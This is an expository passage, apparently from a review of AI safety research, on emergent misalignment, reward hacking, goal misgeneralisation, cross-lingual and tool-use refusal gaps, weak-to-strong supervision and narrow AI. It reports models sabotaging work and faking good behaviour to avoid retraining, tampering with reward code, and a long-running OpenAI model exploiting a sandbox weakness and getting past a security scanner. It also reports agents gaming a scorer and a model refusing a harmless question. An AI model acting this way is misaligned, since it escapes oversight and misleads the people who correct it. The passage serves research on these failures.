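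Giordani also compared the gradients from insecure code with those from identical code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The two sets of gradients were often unrelated or pointed in opposite directions, even though the model had to predict the same answers. The user's request can therefore change what the model learns from the same code, which fits Betley's control experiment. Giordani does not claim that the gradients alone prove erosion.

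Emergent misalignment doesn't require earlier safety training, so the erosion of that training can't be the whole explanation. Betley and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a Qwen base model, which had no safety training to lose. The model answered every question with code, so they asked their questions inside a web-programming task. It gave misaligned answers at a high rate after training on insecure code but not after training on secure code.

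The exact rates for base models are unreliable because insecure code and misaligned answers are hard to tell apart in this test. For example, a web page that pops up the message "join my cult" could count as either. The researchers filtered out answers that merely contained insecure code, but the comparison with secure code is still more informative than the exact rates.

Erosion may still explain some loss of safety after fine-tuning. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model responded unsafely to prompts designed to get around its safety training. The rate was 40.8% before fine-tuning, 47.9% after fine-tuning on secure code and 45.4% after fine-tuning on insecure code. Fine-tuning on even harmless code can apparently weaken a model's resistance to such prompts. But secure code did not make the models in Betley's experiments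 volunteer harmful advice, so the two effects probably have at least partly different causes.

### Why the general solution is easier to learn

A model could fit a dataset of bad medical advice by learning to give bad medical advice or by learning to give bad advice on any subject. Owain Evans (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk about the insecure-code results, suggested that the model learns the broader behaviour because training rewards malicious answers on one subject and does nothing to keep the model aligned on others. Catastrophic forgetting has a similar cause.

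Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, studied why models learn the broader rule rather than the narrow one. They first needed a model that had learned only the narrow rule. Mixing the bad medical advice with good advice on other subjects did not produce one. With 12 good examples for each bad one, the general misalignment disappeared, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

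The solution was to penalise KL divergence from the original model on subjects other than medicine, so that the fine-tuned model's behaviour there could hardly change. In early experiments, a model trained this way gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. Models can therefore represent the narrow rule of giving bad advice only about medicine, even though ordinary fine-tuning does not lead to it.

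Soligo and colleagues then compared the narrow and general solutions in several ways:

- **Efficiency.** They rescaled the changes that fine-tuning had made to the model and measured the loss on the training examples at each size. The general solution reached a lower loss with a smaller change.
- **Stability.** They added random noise to the changes. The loss rose faster for the narrow solution.
- **Further training.** They removed the KL penalty from a narrowly misaligned model and continued training. It drifted back to general misalignment.

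The general direction also had more influence on the model's predictions of pretraining text. This suggests that pretraining had already given the model a broad representation of misalignment, which fine-tuning could strengthen with a small change.

The general rule fits medical examples better than a rule made for them, possibly because the narrow rule must first recognise a question as medical, and the loss heavily penalises the occasional mistake. In the invented example below, each model assigns a probability to the bad answer in the training data, and the narrow model fails to recognise 5% of the questions as medical.

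| Model | Probability on 95% of questions | Probability on the other 5% | Average probability | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.105 |
| Narrow | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.903 | 0.279 |

The narrow model gives the bad answer a slightly higher probability on average than the general model does, but its loss is more than twice as high. Gradient descent would therefore favour the general model.

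This can't be the full explanation. Language models are good at recognising medical questions, so a model could avoid the large losses by treating every doubtful case as medical, without becoming malicious about politics. It is also unclear why pretraining links bad medical advice, insecure code and hostility to humans so closely.

### Learning to exploit a flawed score

Bad behaviour can also spread from tasks that seem harmless. In RL, the score only approximates what the developer wants, and a model may find ways to raise it without doing the task properly, which is called reward hacking. For instance, if an essay's score depends on the number of references, the model may add irrelevant ones. Reward hacking could spread to other tasks if the model learns a general habit of satisfying the grader instead of a trick for one kind of essay.

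In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of reward hacking in low-stakes tasks. The models then exploited flawed scores in new settings, and in some cases also showed misaligned behaviour unrelated to scoring. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Wang, Tian and colleagues connect such results to goal misgeneralisation, in which a model pursues a goal that led to high scores in training but that its designers did not intend.

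A curriculum can make the problem worse. Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on a sequence of tasks that could be exploited in increasingly serious ways, starting with flattery of the user. Learning the early exploits made the models more likely to use later ones, just as easy tasks prepare a model for harder ones when it learns ordinary skills. Some models even tampered with the code that computed their reward, though they had never practised doing so.

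A 2025 experiment at Anthropic by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues used programming tasks from the company's real RL training. Models that learned to cheat on these tasks later cooperated with malicious goals, sabotaged work and behaved well only to avoid being retrained.

Researchers staged all these experiments to some degree. Taylor's models imitated reward hacks that someone had already written, so the results don't show how often a model would discover such hacks itself. Denison's team designed the sequence of exploitable tasks. MacDiarmid's team used real training tasks, but chose ones that models could exploit and told the models about possible exploits beforehand. The experiments show that reward hacking can spread once a model has learned it, but they provide much less evidence about how often this happens in a normal training run, where developers try to fix flawed scores and train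 the model on many other tasks.

### Forecasting misalignment from the training data

Experts did not predict emergent misalignment. Before releasing their first paper, Betley's team gave researchers a long list of possible experimental results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. According to a statement quoted in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025), the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the references to Hitler and the hostility to humans. Soligo and colleagues also report that experts in a pre-registered survey, apparently the same one, failed to predict the effect. The survey was modest, and Evans called it "this little survey" in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Expert intuition was a poor guide to the result, but a systematic method might do better.

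Li and colleagues' distance measure could help predict which prompts a harmful dataset will affect most, but it doesn't show whether a new dataset will cause misalignment at all. It also failed to predict the effect of small changes in wording. Adding random tokens to the end of a question could greatly change how harmful the answers were, but the size and direction of that effect had almost no relation to the change in distance.

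*From Data to Behavior*, published in February 2026, proposes a way to imitate the effect of training without changing any weights. The method runs the training examples through the original model and averages their activations at each layer to get a vector h. It then adds this vector to the activations a for each test question:

ã = a + α · h

where α controls the strength of the effect. The model's answers with the added vector serve as the forecast. This takes about 20% of the computing time of fine-tuning, but the forecaster needs access to the model's activations, which companies rarely provide for closed models.

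Mengru Wang and colleagues tested the method on datasets that look harmless but change a model's preferences. The table shows how often a Qwen model named each item as its favourite.

| Item | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

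The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. The forecast for Reagan had the right direction but badly underestimated the change, and the one for New York was completely wrong. Even the good forecasts are less impressive than they look, because the researchers tried several values of α and reported the best result. Someone making a real forecast would have to choose α before knowing the answer. The choice matters because a value that is too large makes the model produce nonsense.

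In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (September 2026) set up a much larger test, with 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, such as deception, flattery and seeking power. Each of its more than 5,000 questions asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will increase a given failure mode. To count, the increase must be statistically significant and larger than the model's usual drift after training on harmless data.

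Their best forecaster first has a language model read samples of the dataset and report any patterns that might corrupt the target model. It then rates how strongly the data push towards the failure in question and towards any failure at all. Finally, a simple statistical model combines these ratings with how often that failure emerged in earlier training runs and how often the target model already shows it.

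The researchers fitted this forecaster only to weaker target models, then tested it on the five most capable ones and on datasets it had not seen. They measured success mainly by AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case in which the failure increased than to a random case in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. The forecaster scored 0.80, compared with 0.65 for the best language model that was simply asked for a forecast. Target models forecasting their own behaviour scored only 0.45.

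With an AUROC of 0.80, the forecaster is useful for deciding which datasets to inspect first, but it makes many errors. It was right 69.7% of the time on a version of the test with equal numbers of increases and non-increases. Because it relied almost entirely on the rating for general misbehaviour, it is better at spotting data that will make a model misbehave broadly than at predicting which failure will follow. This is consistent with how emergent misalignment spreads.

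The measure of misalignment is also limited. For each failure mode, the models answered 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned option. Whether a model picks the flattering answer from a list of four may not predict whether it flatters users in a real conversation, and it might also do something harmful that was not among the options. The questions also don't test whether a model would carry out a harmful plan over many steps, and they cover only failures the researchers had thought of.

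Of the increases on these questions that followed training on data other than the harmless controls, 15% were under one percentage point. Most people would not call a model that changed so little broadly misaligned. Leaving these cases out hardly affected the forecaster's score, but a forecast that a failure will "emerge" is still little guide to how severe it will be.

Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations. Models trained on the filtered data usually did better on the multiple-choice questions but showed no clear improvement in open conversation. In simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, an automated auditor's score for misaligned behaviour rose by 0.09 after training on the filtered data and by 0.13 after training on the unfiltered data, a difference too small to distinguish from noise. All the forecasts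 concerned supervised fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data and may learn to exploit a score that looked harmless beforehand.

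## Whether safety training carries over to new abilities

Emergent misalignment starts with flawed training data, but a model trained on sound data can also behave badly in a new situation. Safety training covers only some of the situations a model will meet. When the model gains a new ability, such as operating a robot, its earlier skills may carry over without its restraint, so it could competently do a harmful job.

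### Learning the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an agent can keep its abilities in a new environment but pursue the wrong goal. This may be more dangerous than an ordinary failure of ability, in which the agent does nothing sensible, because a capable agent can do more damage.

Their main example uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, so getting the coin and running to the right earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ran past the coin to the end.

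An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, put the rate of these accidental touches at 55.5% and found that a normally trained agent got the coin only 3.6 percentage points more often.

Langosco's agents did much better when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. If an agent that always runs right gets 55.5% of the coins on those levels and all the coins on the rest, it misses fewer than one coin in a hundred overall, so an agent can score almost perfectly in training while pursuing the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was also enough for the agent to collect coins placed anywhere.

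Training levels have to vary in a way that separates the intended goal from a substitute the agent might learn instead. CoinRun's levels already varied widely in layout, but the coin was always by the right-hand wall. In a maze game where the agent had to find cheese in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues widened the area where the cheese could appear. The agent kept relying on location until that area was quite large.

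A teacher that selects levels by regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score, might find the useful variations automatically, because an agent that runs past a reachable coin has high regret. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies this approach. The teacher still needs a level generator that sometimes moves the coin.

### Similar failures in language models

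In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a language model that would generalise badly in a controlled way. They wrote a label, A or B, above each multiple-choice question and fine-tuned a small Gemma model to imitate two characters. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. The fine-tuned model played each character about half the time.

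The researchers then used reinforcement learning (RL) only on questions labelled A. Accuracy on these rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. The model still had the knowledge, but RL had selected Alice, much as the strategy-selection theory would predict.

In another version, the labels were years. Training on questions from 2025 improved the model's answers for that year but not for 2026 or 2027, and further training on 2026 did not help with 2027. A developer who kept correcting such a model on the latest tasks would find that it still failed on each new year's tasks. Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built this failure into the model, so the experiment shows only that good training results and bad generalisation can occur together.

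*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a closer counterpart to CoinRun. The correct answer to every training question was option A, and the model learned to choose by position rather than by correctness. Its behaviour also changed on types of questions it had not been trained on.

Released models can also apply a trained behaviour in the wrong context. In one example from *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model refused to answer a harmless question about buying computer code, citing the question's financial vocabulary. In another, a Gemini model kept analysing code and ignored signs that the user might be in distress. Both habits are useful in other contexts. The examples came from an automated search for such failures, so they don't show how common the failures are.

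### From English to other languages

Most safety training uses English. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) cites an experiment on 23 languages and three model families, in which the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 87.9% to 43.9% in languages with less training text. The models' activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost as well as in English. This suggested that the models could detect harmful requests in these languages but often failed to refuse them.

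*Hard Negatives* itself casts doubt on that interpretation. Earlier tests compared harmful requests with ordinary instructions, so a classifier could do well by detecting alarming subjects. The new test used harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about killing a computer process. A classifier trained on English activations lost less than 0.04 AUROC in languages with plentiful text but 0.20 to 0.42 in languages with little. In those languages, the models may not clearly separate harmful requests from merely alarming ones.

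*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) likewise finds only weak links between a model's activations for low-resource languages and its English representation of harm, though the evidence is correlational. According to *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), safety training transfers better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. Longpre and colleagues found the same for ordinary language skills. But *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, notes that many languages, including African ones, have little pretraining text and few safety examples of their own.

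### From words to actions

An agent acts through tool calls, structured commands that a program carries out, such as sending a payment or fetching a medical record. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six leading models simulated tools in fields such as finance and law. Every model sometimes refused a request in words but made the forbidden tool call anyway. With instructions to check authorisation first, the six models still did this in 219 cases. Blocking the forbidden calls did not make the models attempt fewer. The researchers identified refusals from the wording of the final message, so some refusals came after the model had already acted.

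*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) took the harmful requests that each of five open models had refused in chat and measured how often the model made an unsafe tool call on the matching tool-use request. The last two columns of the table show this rate under neutral instructions and with an added safety reminder.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe call despite refusal in chat, all instructions | Neutral instructions | Safety reminder |
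|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Command R's low figures reflect how rarely it called tools, rather than careful choices. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of having tools, because the tool requests, unlike the chat requests, named specific tools.

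Gupta and colleagues then looked for a cause inside the models and identified a direction in each model's activations associated with refusal. In four of the five models, the signal along this direction was weaker when tools were available, and in all five a weaker signal predicted unsafe tool calls. Restoring the signal prevented 13% to 90% of these calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all. The weaker signal therefore explains only part of the failure.

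The largest drop in refusals occurred in a test with robots. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models five unsafe tasks, including putting a can of compressed air on a burner and stabbing a doll. The models refused 73% of the time when a user asked for instructions in text, but 18% to 25% of the time, depending on the method of control, when they operated a simulated pair of robot arms. Six of the models also operated real arms and refused in 18% of 612 trials when they specified where the grippers should go. Three of those six refused in 41% of 252 trials when they specified joint angles.

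Failure to recognize the objects can't explain the whole drop in refusals. When the researchers listed the objects and asked for a plan in text, the models refused the burner task 73% of the time. They refused to put a screwdriver in a toaster 76% of the time and a lithium battery pack in water 97% of the time. When given the same list and control of the simulated arms, they never refused any of the three tasks. In the 174 real trials in which models went along with the burner task, none mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models cited these hazards in text. The models could identify the hazard in text and could move the can, but didn't combine the two abilities, much like the models that could perform f and g but not g(f(x)).

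Models did not always show less restraint with a robot. The two Claude models never refused the doll task when a user asked about it in text, but models refused it more often than any other task when they controlled the robot's arms. On the real robot, half of the refusals that came before any movement were due to doubt about whether the doll was a real baby. The experiment used only one wording per task, and another language model judged the simulated trials, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

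### Fine-tuning on harmless tasks

Learning a new skill can also make a model less safe in situations it used to handle safely. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama 2 and Mistral models gave harmful answers more often when asked for them after being fine-tuned on harmless data for school mathematics, judging the sentiment of short texts, or coding. These models are old, but a newer Qwen model also gave more unsafe responses after Mengru Wang and colleagues trained it on secure code.

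*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several proposed explanations. Safety training may mainly change the first few tokens of an answer, or depend on a small share of the model's parameters, so that later training easily disrupts it. Or behaviour from pretraining may return, as Giordani argued about insecure code. Developers can filter out openly harmful examples, but the filter won't catch ordinary mathematics problems. *Unforgotten Safety* treats the damage as catastrophic forgetting and adapts remedies designed for that problem.

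### Training on tasks that people can check

Safety researchers also hope transfer will help with work that models may do but people can't reliably judge, such as a million lines of complicated code. A developer could train a model on easier tasks that people can check, then rely on good behaviour to generalise to harder ones.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured how much of the benefit of hard training data a model could get from easy data:

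gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none).

If a model scores 50% on hard test questions without training on easy or hard data, 58% after training on easy data and 60% after training on hard data, then easy data recovers 80% of the gap. On science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions, the figure was usually between 70% and 100%. Training on easy data could even work better than training on hard data when hard questions were costly to label or their labels contained more errors. Hase and colleagues suggested that the easy examples brought out knowledge from pretraining that applied at every level of difficulty.

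*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) trained an evaluator on easy tasks, then used it to judge answers to harder problems, either to choose the best of several or to provide the reward for reinforcement learning. This can work when judging an answer generalises better than producing one.

Later results are less encouraging. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked the questions in six datasets by difficulty, using the records of thousands of language models. They divided each dataset into ten levels, trained models on one level and tested them on the others. Models generalised best to neighbouring levels. As the gap in difficulty grew, training helped less and sometimes made the model worse.

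The two results conflict partly because the studies used different measures of difficulty. Hase and colleagues relied mostly on human measures, such as school grade, which Kordi and colleagues found correlate poorly with difficulty for models. Human measures are more relevant to supervision, which depends on whether people can check the answer. But a developer who selects easy tasks by human standards won't know how much harder the other tasks are for the model.

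How a task is presented also affects whether skill on easy cases transfers. *MetaLint* (2025) trained a model to find violations of simple coding rules, then tested it on harder rules. The skill transferred only when the training examples stated the rule to apply. When the same 50,000 examples came with a generic instruction to find problems, the model scored zero on the hard rules. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that most training methods improved performance on harder versions of a problem, but models had more trouble with the same procedure in a different form.

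### Weak supervisors and strong models

Another approach accepts that supervisors will make mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model to stand in for human supervisors and a large one to stand in for a future system more capable than people:

1. Train the weak model on correct answers, then have it label new examples.
2. Fine-tune the strong model on those imperfect labels.
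3. Fine-tune another copy of the strong model on correct labels, to find the best result it could reach.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (best result − weak supervisor).

If the weak model scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the other two, a PGR of 0.5. On a range of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap under a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, so it did not simply copy its supervisor's errors. Changing the training loss to reward confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. GPT-4 did poorly at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task most relevant to safety training. Burns and colleagues warned that future models might imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's errors.

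*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger improvements when the weak and strong models were closer in size. This is a drawback for a method meant to handle large differences in ability.

The best recent result comes from AI agents that searched for better training methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents work on predicting which chat answers people prefer. Two human researchers spent seven days on four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after 800 total hours of work. Anthropic's summary of the project, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on code.

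When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it gained half a point, which was within noise. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked to a program that scored them against the correct labels. Real supervisors won't have those labels if people can't check the work of a more capable model. Some agents found ways to score well without using the weak supervisor, and the researchers disqualified those entries.

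### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a case in which a new ability exposed gaps in the company's earlier safety work. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Previous models had usually stopped when they reached a limit of their sandbox, the closed environment in which they ran, but the new model often kept trying.

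In one evaluation, the model had to improve the training of a small language model and post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service. The public benchmark's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then published the result. In another case, it got around a security scanner through a series of steps that could each look acceptable alone. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this behaviour, and many safety controls for AI assistants checked only one action at a time.

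OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the incidents. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. The post gives no rates, and the replay covered only situations where the company had already seen the model misbehave.

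### Whether more capable models behave better

A more hopeful view is that broader training should improve safety as well as skill, because a model that understands more can better work out what people want. Burns and colleagues argue that a model able to write complicated code should also be able to tell whether the code follows the user's instructions. Safety training would then only have to bring out knowledge the model already has.

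Several results support this. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, requiring an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reply in the user's language could make it less safe, while the 70-billion-parameter version gave the best combination of safety and replies in the right language. Better vision should also prevent some of the robot failures, since Sun and colleagues found that the real arms failed most often because a model misidentified an object.

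However, greater capability does not reliably stop a model from doing what it refuses to do in text. Among Gupta and colleagues' five models, unsafe calls after a refusal in chat did not consistently rise or fall with model size, though the models differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of size. GPT-5.6 Sol, a far more capable model, refused every text request in the robot experiment but none of its trials on the real arms. It often failed to recognise the doll, but in three attempts it identified the doll correctly and still stabbed it.

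## Keeping a system's range of abilities narrow

If a model's restraint doesn't reliably extend to its new abilities, a developer could try to leave out the dangerous ones. A narrow system would also be easier to test, because it would have fewer combinations of skills to check. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) goes further, arguing that developers should stop short of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and build other kinds of AI instead. The drawbacks of keeping a system narrow depend largely on how much its skills rely on broad training.

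### Many services or one general agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes that general intelligence could come from a collection of AI services instead of a single agent. Each service performs a task of limited scope and duration, such as translating a sentence, and some develop new services. The collection could eventually perform almost every task, although no single service in it would.

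Drexler doubted that one network trained on everything would have a compelling advantage. He pointed out that transfer was difficult even between similar video games. He also thought it implausible that training a single network by reinforcement learning would be the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving. Separate components could still share what they learn. For example, a driving system rarely sees children chasing balls on roads, but it could draw on a general model of human behaviour that also covers playgrounds.

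Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, called these ideas important in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) but was sceptical of many of the conclusions. In 2020 he described a spectrum between a task-based approach, which optimises a system for each task, and a generalisation-based approach, in which a system handles new tasks by reusing what it learned on others. He expected the task-based approach to achieve a lot where data are plentiful, as in driving and perhaps much of medicine and law. But a chief executive's decisions depend on the whole situation of a company, and there are far too few chief executives to provide the training data. For that job, Ngo therefore expected developers to train systems on other tasks with plentiful data and rely on what they learned transferring.

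Ngo was right about how systems would learn. Language and robot models now usually start from broad pretraining, and instruction tuning improves performance on tasks left out of the training mixture. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a later critique, objects that Drexler's report neglected foundation models, large pretrained models that developers adapt to many uses. Drexler's reappraisal, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, concedes that he had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, whereas a single language model can translate, summarise and write code.

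Drexler more accurately predicted how people would use these systems. Developers adapt general models to particular jobs through fine-tuning and prompts, and often combine several models in one product. Training also remains more task-based than Ngo's account might suggest, since developers still give models extensive practice on particular kinds of task. But Drexler also argued that general agents would offer little extra value. In his reappraisal, he accepts that they may be easier to build than he had thought and that developers will probably build them. OpenAI's long-running model was such an agent, and its tasks were not tightly bounded in practice.

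Giving a general model a narrow job doesn't make its abilities narrow. Drexler's services could know a lot about the world, because his scheme limits their tasks and not necessarily their knowledge. Someone with access to the model's weights could still use the model for another purpose. Preventing that requires a model that lacks the abilities needed for that purpose.

### Training only on the narrow task

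*On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) reports that training a model only on the task it will perform, the obvious way to keep it narrow, can fail when skills depend on each other. In experiments on an artificial task, networks sometimes had to train on a wide range of data to learn a narrow skill within it. The broad data acted as a curriculum, because the simpler skills it taught made the harder one much faster to learn. Similarly, a model trained only on long division would have to discover multiplication and subtraction from examples that require both.

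A developer could instead train a broad model and then prune it, which means removing the parts of the network that the narrow task doesn't need. But the same experiments showed that skills often aren't confined to parts that can be removed separately, so pruning may damage a skill the developer wants or leave an unwanted one in place. The researchers tried adding a term to the training loss that concentrates the wanted skills in particular parts of the network while the model unlearns the others.

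### Removing subjects from pretraining data

Another approach keeps most of the broad training but leaves out one subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons, using published biology as a relatively harmless substitute for truly dangerous information. Their filter had two stages:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The filter kept any document that contained fewer than two of these terms, which let through about 92% of the pretraining data.
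2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and estimated how likely each was to contain the unwanted knowledge. The filter discarded those above a chosen threshold.

The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train a model. The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered data. For another, they removed every document flagged by the word list, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in a final stage of higher-quality data. For a third, they also used the classifier in the final stage and removed only 5.0% of the documents there, keeping nearly half of those the word list had flagged.

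The standard multiple-choice test can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model judges each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and they showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

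The filtered models also substantially resisted relearning the removed knowledge, even after the team fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of that kind of text over about 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much training, since it took about 17 hours on two processors. They think good data would be harder to obtain than the computing power, because the test and its accompanying documents reportedly cost more than $200,000 to produce.

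The protection largely disappeared when the prompt contained the information. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract. Filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read and apply them, so a model with a search tool could recover much of what it lacked. But a person with the same search tool could find the text directly, which limits how much the model adds. A company that keeps its model's weights private could restore the missing knowledge for trusted users by giving only them access to a database of the removed material.

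The experiment tested factual knowledge in fairly weak models, not the ability to carry out a project. Filtering seems to work less well on behaviour than on facts. O'Brien and colleagues cite experiments in which removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. They suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on any particular fact.

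Filtering whole documents also discards harmless text that appears beside unwanted text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens gives a better trade-off between suppressing an ability and preserving the rest. The method became more effective as models grew, but the paper warns that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a few examples that the filter missed or that appear in the prompt. The paper recommends tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters, and the largest current models are probably far bigger.

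### Removing knowledge after training

Retraining a large model without one subject is expensive, so developers would prefer to delete the knowledge from a finished model, which is called unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, one of the strongest unlearning methods. Circuit breaking trains small adapters to keep the model's activations unchanged on harmless text. It also trains them to make the activations on text about the unwanted subject orthogonal to the original ones (with a dot product of zero), so that later layers can no longer use the information.

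The table compares the two methods.

| Test | Filtered data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Less knowledge than the unfiltered model | Slightly less again |
| Fine-tuning on the removed subject | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Fails more than ten times sooner |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text | Knowledge does not return | Knowledge returns quickly |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | Answers well | Often fails to answer |
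| Fine-tuning, with the answer in the prompt | Answers | Answers |

Using both methods together gave the best protection overall, but even this combination failed the last test.

The Wikipedia result is the most revealing because those articles were not chosen to teach the missing biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the model. O'Brien and colleagues cite Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning tends to add a thin "wrapper" over existing abilities without changing them much. Further training can remove the wrapper. Spurious forgetting works similarly, as does the narrow misalignment that became general once its penalty was removed.

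### Why related knowledge can restore a removed ability

Even when the information is completely gone, a model can learn it faster than a model starting from nothing because it already has many of the features it needs, as in the theory of task diversity. A filter that removes one specialised subject still leaves the model with the neighbouring science, the technical vocabulary and the ability to follow a written method. For example, a model that already knows a dozen board games can learn a new one from a page of instructions.

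Larger models probably relearn removed subjects more easily. Hernandez and colleagues found that larger models gained more from the same pretraining. If this also applies to relearning removed subjects, a filter that protects a small model may protect a large one for less time. But they did not test filtered data, so their finding is only a reason to test larger models.

A model can rebuild some kinds of removed knowledge more easily than others. It can't deduce an arbitrary measurement that appears in only one paper, but it might work out a procedure by combining steps it learned elsewhere, as the models trained on chains of functions did. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove the component skills too, many of which have ordinary uses.

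Replacing the removed facts with false information did not solve the problem. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the biology documents with errors and mixed the results into training. Fine-tuning on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology writing helped the models guess the answers, even though its facts were wrong.

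### Small specialised models

A company that wants a narrow model for everyday work may care more about cost than safety. It can distil one from a large model using examples of a single job, and if those examples leave out an unwanted skill, the small model may never acquire it. O'Brien and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which distillation on filtered data robustly suppressed abilities, but only in models with up to 500 million parameters and against at most 500 steps of fine-tuning.

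NVIDIA's position paper *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) argues that small models are often the more economical choice for AI agents, which mostly repeat a few simple operations, such as filling in a form for another program. A model with 7 billion parameters can often do this work, and costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. Developers can also fine-tune it in a few hours to use only one output format, whereas a general model may occasionally switch to another.

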